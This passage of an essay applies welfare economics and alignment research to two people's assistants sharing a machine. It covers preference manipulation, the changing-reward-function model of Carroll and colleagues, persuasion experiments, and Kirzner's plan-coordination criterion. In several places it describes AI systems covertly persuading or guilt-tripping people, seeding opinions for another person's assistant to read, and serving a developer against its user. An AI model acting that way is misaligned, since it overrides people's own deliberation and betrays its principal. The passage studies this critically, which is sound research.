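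Ana and Ben may not accept an allocation when both prefer a different one. They can swap slots without telling the scheduler, so a designer who wants the original allocation to last has to forbid trades or persuade them not to make any. People can also leave a shared system, and they have a reason to if its welfare measure regularly disappoints everyone. Critch warns that people or countries who can't agree on how a shared AI system should behave may each get their own, and that the separate systems may then compete.

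How often fairness conflicts with unanimous preferences depends on the size of the group. Chang notes that a single person who prefers the fair outcome because it is fair removes the conflict, since the alternative is then no longer unanimously preferred. Among millions of people there will nearly always be such a person, so the Pareto principle rarely applies and giving it up changes little. Among two or three people who share a machine, unanimous preferences are common, and overruling them needs a better justification.

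When Ana's assistant has talked Ben out of wanting the machine, a designer who still reserves the afternoon for Ben's work goes against what both Ana and Ben now want. The designer can defend that decision only by appealing to something other than their current wishes.

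## Preferences that an AI system can change

Whether a designer should keep the afternoon for Ben seems to depend on why he stopped wanting it. He may have found that his jobs finish sooner on his laptop. He may have given up hope after months of failing to get a slot. Ana's assistant may have shown him, with accurate figures, that her work is more urgent, or it may have sent him reproachful messages every evening until he felt guilty about asking. Ben's preferences could be identical in all these cases, and a measure that uses only those preferences would treat the cases alike. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfying expressed preferences doesn't distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that shape what people want.

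### Learning and adaptation

When Ben switches to his laptop, he has learned something, and an assistant that kept booking the machine for him would be acting on a mistake he has already corrected. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose moral judgements vary over time. Some are still working out their views as they make decisions, so their later choices are a better guide for an AI system than their earlier ones.

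Giving up after months without a slot is different. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. For a utilitarian, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preferences are a poor justification for denying him the grapes. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

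Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry mainly about people whose preferences have adapted to poverty or oppression. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes Sen's remark that someone hungry and ill can score high on desire-fulfilment after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She admits that her list of central human capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves, which exposes her to a charge of paternalism.

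Outside observers can't easily tell whether someone has adapted. The philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and would probably not have formed in better conditions. She also warns that observers may mistake a real obstacle for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Robeyns reports mixed evidence on how common adaptation is. Tania Burchardt found in British data that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in education chose to do so, while David Clark found only limited support for the adaptation argument in development studies.

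People's preferences can adapt without anyone persuading them. If Ana's assistant books both of the machine's slots every day for six months, Ben may lose interest in using it without receiving any messages. A rule against manipulative messages wouldn't prevent this.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the aim and relies on facts and sound reasons, which the other person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. The accurate figures about Ana's deadline are rational persuasion, and the reproachful messages are manipulation.

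Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups their accounts into three families:

- **Bypassing reason.** On one version, manipulation is hidden influence. This fits subliminal advertising but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence brings in dressing up for a job interview.
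- **Trickery.** The manipulator induces a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion or excessive guilt. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello, but a teenager who nags for a phone needn't trick anyone.
- **Pressure.** The manipulator makes refusal costly without going as far as coercion. This covers nagging, and most philosophers who mention it accept that manipulation also takes other forms.

For judging AI agents, it seems best to use a definition that combines several accounts of manipulation. Under this definition, an agent manipulates someone when it changes what they believe, want or do by deceiving them, hiding the influence, or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them reasons they can assess. Some cases remain borderline, such as an accurate but one-sided choice of facts.

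It also leaves out intention, which many definitions for humans include. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain that a system can learn manipulative behaviour its designers never wanted, either by imitating human text or because the behaviour earns better feedback. They describe manipulation along four dimensions: whether training rewards the influence, whether the system acts as if it were planning the influence, whether the person is unaware of it, and whether it causes harm. One possible test for planning is to block one route of influence and see whether the system finds another.

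Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself because it fails to respect the person's deliberation. They count any bad result as a further harm. If Ana's assistant lies to Ben about the machine and he moves to a laptop that happens to be faster, the assistant has wronged him even though his work benefits.

### Ben after persuasion

Suppose Ana's assistant persuades Ben that he doesn't want the machine. He now values Ana having both slots at 4, the split at 1, and everything else at 0.

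| Outcome | Ana | Ben before | Ben after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has both slots | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben has both slots | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| They split | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| They clash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving Ana both slots now scores (4, 4), a Pareto improvement on every other outcome. The total of 8 is also higher than 6, the best total available while Ben still wanted the machine. A system rewarded for the total therefore gains more by changing Ben's preferences than by scheduling the machine well. Moving from the split to this outcome lowers Ben's score by 3 and the total from 6 to 4 when measured by his original preferences.

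A designer could object that 8 and 6 aren't comparable, because a unit of utility for the persuaded Ben may not equal a unit for the original one. This is the same problem as comparing Ana with Ben, except that the comparison is between one person at two different times. If the designer divided the persuaded Ben's utilities by four, the new total would be only 5. But rescaling doesn't affect the Pareto test, because once Ben has changed, he and Ana both prefer that she have the machine.

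### A model in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal model of this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning in which an AI system takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's action can change $\theta$ along with $s$:

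$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The reward function thus becomes part of what the system can act on. Treating $\theta$ as one more component of the state describes how Ben will change, but doesn't settle which version of Ben should evaluate each day. Someone has to choose, for example between his current, initial and final selves:

$$U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t), \quad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0), \quad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)$$

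Here $r_t(\theta)$ is the reward that $R_\theta$ gives to step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps over which the system plans.

The choice matters even over three days. A scheduler that maximises Ana and Ben's total could either split the slots between them every day or give Ana both slots from the start. If it gives Ana both, it spends the first day persuading Ben not to want the machine, and by evening he has permanently stopped wanting it.

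If Ben's preferences on each day determine that day's score, persuasion scores $4 + 8 + 8 = 20$ and splitting scores 18. Persuasion scores lower than splitting on the first day, because Ben still wants the machine, but higher on the later days. Over two days the options tie at 12, and over one day splitting wins 6 to 4. If Ben's final preferences determine every day's score, persuasion wins 24 to 18, and it would win even over a single day. If his initial preferences determine every day's score, splitting wins 18 to 12.

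Carroll and colleagues think that common training methods resemble the objectives that favour persuasion. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time rely on users' reactions at each moment, as the current-self objective does. Chatbots are usually trained on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to the final-self objective and may help explain why they flatter users.

They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the person than before, the current-self objective favours the change once the system plans far enough ahead. The scheduler can earn an average of 8 after the change and 6 before it.

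The current-self objective can favour influence that every version of the person opposes. In one example, a person at first rates inaction at 5 and interference at 0. After interference, they rate inaction at 25 and further interference at 20. They always prefer inaction by 5 points, but the system scores highest by interfering on every step except the last, because interference raises the person's later ratings of both options, and 20 points a step is better than 5.

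Serving the initial self avoids this but tends to freeze preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then keeps encouraging those patterns when he might have begun to question them. If training began after Ben had lost interest in the machine, the scheduler would have a reason to persuade him again whenever his interest returned. The initial-self objective does not rule out influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, so the system encourages him to become one. He then hates the life and wants to stop, but according to his initial preferences the system should keep him working as a poet.

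The table applies the paper's eight objectives to the three-day problem. It assumes that Ben would have kept wanting the machine if the scheduler had not influenced him.

| Objective | Who evaluates each day | Best plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ben as he is that day | Persuade | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final | Ben as he is at the end | Persuade | Rewards almost any successful influence |
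| Initial | Ben as he was at the start | Split | Tends to freeze preferences |
| Natural shifts | Ben as he would have become without the system | Split | Gives up on helping him develop further |
| Constrained real-time | Ben as he is that day, with influence forbidden | Split | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Ben as he is that day, planning one day ahead | Split | Allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
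| Privileged | A version of Ben chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Requires the designer to choose, perhaps an idealised Ben |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Ben that could exist | Split, on one baseline | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and the last two letters stand for "unambiguously desirable". A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

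$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The system then picks a Pareto-efficient policy from those that qualify. It may influence the person only if all their possible selves would accept the result. This extends to the shared machine by giving Ana, the original Ben and the persuaded Ben a veto each. If Ana and Ben would split the day without the scheduler, the original Ben vetoes giving Ana both slots. But if the machine would otherwise stand idle, he has no grounds to veto this, because he gets 0 either way. The protection therefore depends on the baseline, as it did with the Nash product.

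Even with better mathematics, someone may still have to judge which changes to people's preferences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compare an AI system that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist with one that nudges a tired woman to exercise. Both people object beforehand and approve afterwards, and the two cases are represented by identical numbers. Many readers will want to forbid the first and allow the second, but a formula that takes only those numbers as input must treat them the same way.

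### How much language models change people

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They recruited registered voters in three American states to use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other versions behaved normally, but one group using them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

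Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote on the policy.

The small covert effect is only partly reassuring, because basic income rarely came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and conversation starters to the platform, 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. Ana's assistant would have to discuss the machine with Ben to schedule it. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This result is probably a better guide to the effect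 of an assistant that has to discuss the same subject repeatedly.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, while control groups read information cards that also favoured one side. The researchers told some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics and gave others only a hidden goal. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, including what people did when money was at stake, though results varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A developer who counts such tactics in transcripts may therefore learn little about how much the model influenced people.

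Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured which values people put first, which is closer to what a welfare measure takes as input than opinions about policy are. They asked 200 American adults to give advice on real dilemmas, some after talking for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and others after reading a fixed AI-written text. They instructed the models not to recommend anything or advocate any value, but the conversations still moved people towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the fixed text. The difference had almost vanished by the next task, so people may have been reporting what was on their minds rather than a lasting change in what they cared about.

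Other experiments found that AI assistants shifted opinions without being told to persuade. In the spoken conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a non-directive assistant moved opinions by 0.37 on the study's scale. Assistants that argued for a side moved them by 0.96 in one direction and 0.38 in the other. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, and 31% did so after talking to a balanced one. That study had only 83 participants. It also compared chatbots only with each other, so some of the 31% might have changed their minds without talking to a chatbot.

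These experiments make it plausible that Ana's assistant could influence Ben, particularly if it raised the subject openly and often. However, none of them tested a personal assistant that spent months trying to change what someone wanted for themselves.

### Several agents and several people

Ben also has an assistant, but it has no reason to protect him if its goal is to satisfy his current preferences. Ben gets 3 from the split before the persuasion, and 4 from Ana having both slots afterwards. By its own standard, Ben's assistant should therefore support what Ana's assistant is doing. To protect him, it would have to give some weight to what he wanted before.

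Persuasion in both directions is no better. Suppose Ben's assistant also persuades Ana, so that she values Ben having both slots at 4, the split at 1 and everything else at 0. Each now wants the other to have both slots. Giving both slots to either of them yields a total of 4 and the split yields 2, so they are in conflict again, with less to gain than before.

Agents can also influence one another. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measured how language models' own choices changed after they read other people's opinions. Replacing a Reddit comment with one supporting the opposite side changed the probability of a given choice by about 56 percentage points on housing, 40 on energy and 28 on work. Ana's assistant might therefore try to influence Ben's assistant instead of Ben, by putting a few opinions about the machine where his assistant will read them. Ben would still want his slot,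 and a survey of his preferences would show no change, but his assistant might stop asking for the slot.

Having several assistants also makes it harder to say who influenced whom. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Suppose Ana's assistant and the neighbour Carla's assistant both press Ben to give up the machine, and either alone would have succeeded. If one of them had done nothing, Ben would still have changed his mind, so by this definition neither assistant influenced him. An auditor would have to consider what would have happened if both had done nothing.

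Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could cover groups if $\theta$ stood for the combined preferences of a whole society. This would help researchers study how norms drift, but it would hide what happened to Ben, because it would record only that the group's best attainable total had risen from 6 to 8. Using a variety of models may not help much either. Rahman and colleagues found that all three of their models moved people in much the same direction, and *DeliberationBench* (2026), with 4,088 participants and six models, found no significant differences between the models' effects on opinion.

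### Baselines, penalties and consent

One remedy is to compare how Ben changed with how he would have changed without the system. This is better than comparing him with his earlier self, since people change all the time, often for good reasons. But how he would have changed is hard to estimate. Velez and colleagues could do this for a group by random assignment, but their comparison group also used a chatbot, so they measured the effect of the hidden instruction, not of having an assistant. Ben himself has no comparison group. And if, without the system, he would have resigned himself to never getting a slot, this baseline would treat that resignation as the standard.

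*DeliberationBench* instead checks whether conversations with AI models change people's views in the same way as deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. This comparison allows for learning, which a baseline of natural change would count as interference. However, it requires agreement that the deliberative process was a good one, and people are unlikely to hold a deliberative poll on something like Ben's afternoon slot.

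A designer who has a baseline can penalise departures from it. Over $N$ days, persuading Ben beats splitting by $2N - 4$ under the current-self objective, so a single penalty of 20 no longer deters persuasion once the scheduler plans more than twelve days ahead. A penalty of 2 for each day that Ben's preferences differ from their natural course would work over any period. But the same penalty would apply if the scheduler changed his preferences by telling him, truthfully, that his jobs would run faster on his laptop.

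Carroll, Chan and colleagues also mention training the system as if its actions had no effect on the parts of a person that it should leave alone. The system then has no reason to change Ben in order to raise its score. It could still change him as a side effect, as the system does with the reluctant poet.

Consent handles learning better, because Ben can agree to hear arguments about who needs the machine without agreeing to have someone wear him down. He has to agree beforehand, because the persuaded Ben will approve if the scheduler asks him afterwards, which amounts to using the final-self objective again. He also needs to know whose assistant is talking to him and what its goal is. Telling him may not be enough. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's attitudes moved towards a biased writing assistant's side even after a warning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*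 (2026) proposes an interface that exposes manipulative tactics during the conversation, while the user can still resist them.

The scheduler can also take an easy precaution without knowing why Ben changed. It can let Ana use the afternoon while Ben keeps the right to take it back at any time, without asking her or her assistant. If he really has a faster laptop, nobody loses anything. If the messages wore him down and the effect fades, as it did within one task for Rahman and colleagues' participants, he can have his slot again. The precaution won't help him if he has adapted so thoroughly that he never thinks of taking it back.

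## Coordination of plans as a measure

If Ben keeps the right to take the afternoon back, he can act on plans he hasn't made yet, and nobody needs to estimate how much the afternoon is worth to him. Economists of the Austrian school study markets as processes of discovery and distrust attempts to add up people's welfare. They similarly judge a whole economy by whether people's plans fit together well enough for everyone to carry them out.

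The idea comes from Friedrich Hayek's *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), which treats a society as in equilibrium when its members' plans are mutually compatible. Plans usually include guesses about other people. Ben's assistant may plan to send a job at two o'clock because it expects the machine to be free, while Ana's assistant plans to send one to the same machine at the same time. At least one plan will fail. If Ana's assistant had planned to finish by noon, both could have gone ahead.

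Hayek used coordination to explain what equilibrium is, but it was Israel Kirzner of New York University who proposed it as a measure of welfare. In *Coordination as a Criterion for Economic "Goodness"*, first published in 1998, Kirzner (2000) argued that economists could judge an event or policy by how well it coordinates independent decision-makers. He wanted to avoid treating society as if it had a welfare of its own, so his criterion refers only to each person's preference ranking. It takes people's starting positions as given.

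### The coordinated state and the process towards it

One of the two variants of Kirzner's criterion applies to states of affairs. A state is fully coordinated when each person's actions correctly take into account what the others are doing and what they would do if that person acted differently.

The part about what others would do makes this stricter than Hayek's compatibility. Suppose Ana owns the machine and uses it all day, while Ben expects this and works on a slow laptop. Their plans are compatible. But giving up the afternoon would lower Ana's payoff only from 4 to 3, and having it would raise Ben's from 0 to 3. If Ben paid Ana an amount worth 2 to each of them for the afternoon, their payoffs would be (5, 1) instead of (4, 0). Ben has not accounted for Ana's willingness to sell, so the state is not fully coordinated.

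The other variant is about the process: an event or policy is good if it helps people move towards a better-coordinated state, even if they never reach it. Say Ana would sell the afternoon for 10 dollars and Ben would pay 20, but neither knows this. Their neighbour Carla finds out, buys the slot for 12 dollars and sells it to Ben for 18. Kirzner would call Carla an entrepreneur, someone alert to opportunities that others have missed. Her 6-dollar profit was available only because Ana and Ben had overlooked each other, and her trade corrects that mistake. A public list of spare slots would also be good by this standard, because it would make such mistakes easier to notice.

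Prices coordinate much of what people plan in a large economy. In 1963, Kirzner, in *Efficiency, Coordination, and the Market Economy*, described them as guiding people towards decisions that implicitly reflect conditions across the whole market. Entrepreneurs also help explain who changes prices, which standard theory leaves out. According to Boettke and D'Amico (2010), in *Corridors, Coordination, and the Entrepreneurial Theory of the Market Process*, Kenneth Arrow had pointed out in 1959 that if everybody takes prices as given, nobody is left to change them.

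### How coordination differs from Pareto efficiency

Like the Pareto test, Kirzner's criterion relies on people's own preferences and doesn't add them up. But the two can disagree. In *Coordination in the History of Economics*, Klein and Orsborn imagine a country where everyone drives on the left, although the design of their cars makes driving on the right more convenient. Each driver gets a payoff of 1 on the left and would get 2 if everyone switched, so switching together is a Pareto improvement. Yet the drivers' plans fit together, and each driver correctly expects the others would stay on the left if she alone moved over. The arrangement seems to meet Kirzner's definition of full coordination despite being inefficient.

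An outcome can also be efficient while somebody's plan fails. Suppose payments are impossible and Ana has reserved the machine for the whole day. Ben's assistant has no record of this and submits an afternoon job, which the scheduler rejects. Ana having both slots is Pareto-efficient, but Ben's plan has failed, and only the coordination criterion captures that failure. The protection this gives Ben is limited, though. If the scheduler notifies him in the morning that the machine is full, he can plan something else, and his new plan can succeed without his getting any more machine time.

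Neither criterion helps much in deciding who should own the machine. If Ana owns it and sells Ben the afternoon as above, they get (5, 1). If Ben owns it and sells Ana the morning on the same terms, they get (1, 5). Both outcomes are fully coordinated and efficient. According to Klein and Orsborn, Kirzner allows comparisons of coordination only between voluntary developments within one system of property rights, so his criterion can't be used to judge taking the machine from one person and giving it to the other.

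### Is the criterion too loose?

Daniel Klein has been Kirzner's most persistent critic, even though he comes from the same tradition and shares his liking for free markets. He and Orsborn distinguish two meanings of coordination. Mutual coordination is people meshing their actions with one another, as drivers do when they keep to the same side of the road. Concatenate coordination is a pleasing arrangement of many parts, like the colours an interior designer chooses for a room or the thousands of jobs that go into making a woollen coat. Klein and Orsborn think Hayek nearly always meant concatenate coordination, and that Kirzner wrongly attributed his own idea to Hayek.

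They also find the notion of a plan too vague to support a precise criterion. People often act on hopes and half-formed intentions, so it may be unclear whether things went as planned. Plans are also hard for outsiders to observe. A person who has learned to expect little will rarely be disappointed. Even life in a prison could satisfy Kirzner's definition, since guards and prisoners may know what to expect from each other. Conversely, someone who fails to notice a valuable new service for a year has missed an opportunity without any plan going wrong.

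Kirzner's restriction to voluntary developments would exclude the prison. However, Klein and Orsborn think the restriction removes much of the reason for having a criterion, because people mostly want one to compare different rules. They add that Kirzner doesn't keep to the restriction, since he also says price ceilings damage coordination.

A more serious problem concerns people who lose from competition. Suppose Ana makes money by renting out her spare slots, but her plan fails when Carla opens a cheaper computing service next door. Kirzner answers that people will eventually be disappointed if their plans depend on wrong beliefs about what others will do. On this view, Carla only revealed a mistake that Ana had already made. Klein and Orsborn reply that Ana's plan would have worked if Carla had not opened her service. Concluding that coordination improved overall requires weighing Ana's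 failed plan against the savings of Carla's customers, which is the kind of aggregation Kirzner wanted to avoid. Klein and Orsborn seem to be right about this.

Klein and Briggeman, in *Israel Kirzner on Coordination and Discovery*, would keep Kirzner's main conclusions in a weaker form, claiming that gainful entrepreneurial action in the market usually improves coordination, where Kirzner claims that it always does. They would also judge coordination by how pleasing the whole arrangement is. Klein and Orsborn suggest imagining an impartial mind that sees all of it, and admit that this mind's standards are somewhat "loose, vague, and indeterminate", a phrase they take from Adam Smith.

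In *The Meaning of "Economic Goodness"*, Kirzner (2010) rejected both Klein and Briggeman's criticism and their replacement. He thought they had ruled out any purely economic standard of good and bad from the start, and that their specific objections came from misunderstanding his work. Boettke and D'Amico quote him as wanting to keep the public from dismissing economists' findings as ideology, which helps explain why he wanted a criterion that didn't depend on anyone's taste.

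Boettke and D'Amico defend Kirzner by distinguishing between economic activity and the framework around it, which includes the law, the monetary system and shared moral beliefs. They call the space within this framework a corridor. Inside the corridor some plans will fail and others will succeed unexpectedly, but the search for profit keeps moving prices towards what people want and what resources and technology allow. A single failed plan is therefore not a counterexample. This is a reasonable defence of Kirzner as a theorist of markets, but less useful to someone designing a multi-agent system, who has to choose the rules and perhaps the currency, and so can't treat the framework as given.

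### Unfinished plans and unequal shares

Gloria-Palermo and Palermo (2005), in *Austrian Economics and Value Judgments*, argue that the plan-coordination criterion contradicts the rest of Austrian economics. Austrians describe the market as a process in which people keep discovering that their plans don't fit and revising them. If all the plans became compatible, the process would stop. So a market that works as the Austrians describe is always at least partly uncoordinated, and therefore inefficient by their own criterion.

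The process variant partly answers the problem because it assesses whether plans are becoming better coordinated and doesn't require full coordination. But it relies on change moving towards coordination. Garello, in *Entrepreneurship and Progress*, rejects Kirzner's criterion because entrepreneurs can also move an economy away from coordination. A defender could argue that markets leave fewer plans unfulfilled than other systems do. Gloria-Palermo and Palermo point out that this argument requires someone to decide whose plans may fail and how much failure is acceptable, which brings back comparisons between people.

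They also object to how Austrians deal with distribution. A theorem in mainstream economics shows that, under certain conditions, a society can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting a competitive market operate. In principle, economists can therefore recommend markets without endorsing the existing distribution of wealth. The conditions are very unrealistic because they exclude public goods and side effects on third parties, but the argument is at least consistent.

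Kirzner can't use this argument because he denies that production and distribution are separate. In his view, the market distributes goods in the course of producing them, and how much it produces depends on what each person expects to receive. If the scheduler takes away Carla's profit from reselling the afternoon, she may not look for the next opportunity. This is a serious point about incentives, but it doesn't show that her profit is fair or that Ana should have owned the machine in the first place. Gloria-Palermo and Palermo conclude that the Austrians approve of the market's distribution without admitting that this is a value judgement.

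### Counting planned uses

Kirzner did not offer a formula. As an illustration only, suppose a scheduler lists every slot that Ana and Ben each plan to use and counts how many of these planned uses happen.

| Plans | They split | Ana has both slots |
|---|---|---|
| Ana plans the morning, Ben the afternoon | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Ana plans both slots, Ben the afternoon | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Each plans both slots | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
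| Ana plans both slots, Ben none | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The split has the higher count when Ana and Ben want different slots. When they want the same slot, the split and Ana's monopoly have equal counts, because the count doesn't depend on whose plan succeeds. A clash scores zero in every row, so the count does at least identify the outcome that helps nobody.

These results also depend on what the scheduler counts. If each person plans to use both slots and the scheduler counts only complete plans, the monopoly fulfils one plan out of two and the split fulfils neither. If it counts jobs instead, Ana's assistant can divide the work for each slot into ten jobs while Ben's assistant lists one job per slot. The monopoly then fulfils 20 of 22 planned jobs and the split only 11. The vagueness of plans, which Klein and Orsborn complain about, is therefore a practical problem for anyone trying to measure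 coordination.

Plans are probably easier to observe when AI agents make them. A scheduler can store each agent's bookings and cancellations, whereas nobody records a person's vague intentions. But the record covers only what the agent planned, and people often discover what they want only after seeing a result they dislike. Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, a post about a 2026 paper by McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin, describes a household whose agent buys electricity overnight, charges the car and adjusts the heating. All of the agent's plans may succeed while the family wakes up in a house that is too cold.

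In the bottom row of the table, Ana's assistant has persuaded Ben that he doesn't want the machine, and her monopoly now gets a perfect score. The assistant can achieve this without changing what Ben wants, by convincing him that he will never get a slot, because someone who expects to be refused may stop making plans. This makes the count even easier to manipulate than a measure of preference satisfaction, which would still include Ben's unmet preference for the afternoon.

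Counting Ben's original plans instead would tend to keep them fixed, as the initial-self objective does with preferences. But a count of current plans is also a poor measure when people drop plans for good reasons. If a friend lends Ana and Ben a much better machine, they may both abandon their bookings and be happier, even though the count falls from 2 of 2 to 0.

### Voluntary requests under fixed rules

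A designer can use the idea of coordination without counting anything. The system would then consist of fixed rules under which agents make requests that other agents can accept or refuse. Suppose Ana owns the morning slot and Ben owns the afternoon slot. Their assistants may swap, sell or lend these slots. The scheduler only records who owns each slot and blocks anyone else from using it, so it never has to decide whose work is more important.

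Computers already work partly in this way. The seL4 operating system has a small core that enforces simple rules about which programs may call which others. The core can enforce these rules without any information about what the programs are for, and the specialised knowledge stays inside the programs. Supporters of voluntary cooperation see human institutions in similar terms. Buyers and sellers with different religions can trade without settling which religion is true, and a constitution that divides power among several bodies can prevent tyranny without defining the ideal society. These supporters hope the same approach could accommodate many AI systems with different goals, each too small to dominate the rest.

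The approach also deals with some hostile preferences. Bob, who wants heretics punished, can ask other people to change how they live, but they can refuse, and he can't claim compensation merely because he dislikes the way they live.

The rules alone don't make an agent faithful to its principal. Ben may need to let his assistant trade the afternoon slot for him, and it could then sell the slot too cheaply to a friend of its developer. Access controls won't stop this, since the assistant is allowed to sell. Ben also has to choose the assistant carefully, explain what he wants, check what it does and make sure that its developer doesn't profit from cheating him.

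A harder problem is that people make systematic mistakes, and a much more capable agent could find and exploit them. Ana's assistant might offer Ben free data storage in return for permanent rights to the afternoon. Ben accepts because he underestimates how much computing he will need next year. Nobody lies to him or forces him, and both sides keep the agreement, but he would have been better off refusing. To block such trades, the designer would need a way to recognise which trades are good for people. That is a large part of aligning AI with human values, a problem that fixed rules were supposed to avoid.

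Defenders can reply that people already trade with companies that know far more than they do, and that competition, advisers and consumer law provide some protection. Ben could have his own assistant check the offer, and if it is about as capable as Ana's, it may detect the problem. But this works only while capable agents remain available to everyone and loyal to their users. It also does little for people who have nothing that a more capable agent wants. Orangutans have gained little from the growth of voluntary trade among humans, because they can't take part in it and humans can take their forests without asking.

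### A simulated market of agents

Voluntary requests can overwhelm the people or agents who receive them, even when nobody exploits anyone. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay by Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan published with code, tests this in a simulated market where customers look for contractors. Some jobs, such as mounting a television, are easy to describe on a standard form, while others, such as repairing a historic staircase, are harder.

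Each simulated customer has a true set of six weights, adding up to 1, for how much they care about different attributes of a contractor. The platform sees only what the customer reveals, either on a form or in free text that software interprets. Imas and Krishnan score each match by how well the contractor fits the customer's true weights, minus the cost of searching:

$$q = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k a_k - c$$

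Here $w_k$ is the customer's weight on attribute $k$, $a_k$ is how much of that attribute the contractor has, and $c$ is the search cost. AI helped in small markets. Matches improved when a language model read what customers had written, and most of the gain came from the model's ability to interpret messy text rather than from follow-up questions.

Then Imas and Krishnan gave every customer an agent that could write to contractors. Contractors received five times as many requests but answered only 2% of them, down from 48%, so customers got about a fifth as many replies as before. Net welfare fell by 88%. Each agent had a good reason to send its requests, but their plans were incompatible because they all relied on contractors having time to answer.

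Introducing money and prices recovered most of the lost welfare. Customers could now signal how strongly they wanted a contractor, so not every customer had to contact every contractor. When $n$ customers and $n$ contractors all write to one another, the number of exchanges grows with $n^2$, but with a common price it grows roughly with $n$. The result supports Kirzner's view that prices coordinate people who know little about each other. It also supports Boettke and D'Amico's emphasis on the framework, since Imas and Krishnan had to supply the price mechanism themselves. In an earlier experiment they ran, agents left to trade with each other had not formed markets spontaneously.

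The simulation is weaker evidence for coordination as a measure of welfare. The 88% figure measures how well matches served customers' true preferences after search costs, which is a form of preference satisfaction. The share of requests answered is closer to a measure of coordination. Both measures fell in this simulation, but if most customers had stopped sending requests, contractors could have answered all the remaining ones while many people went without a contractor. The true preferences were also fixed from the start, so the experiment can't show what happens when agents try to change them.

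Other work on markets of AI agents finds similar problems with scale. In the simulated marketplace of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), assistants for consumers dealt with agents for businesses. The best models came close to the highest achievable welfare only when search worked ideally, and performance dropped sharply as the market grew. *The Coasean Singularity* predicts that agents will reduce the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts, but will also cause congestion and make prices harder to understand, and it leaves the net effect on welfare as an open question.

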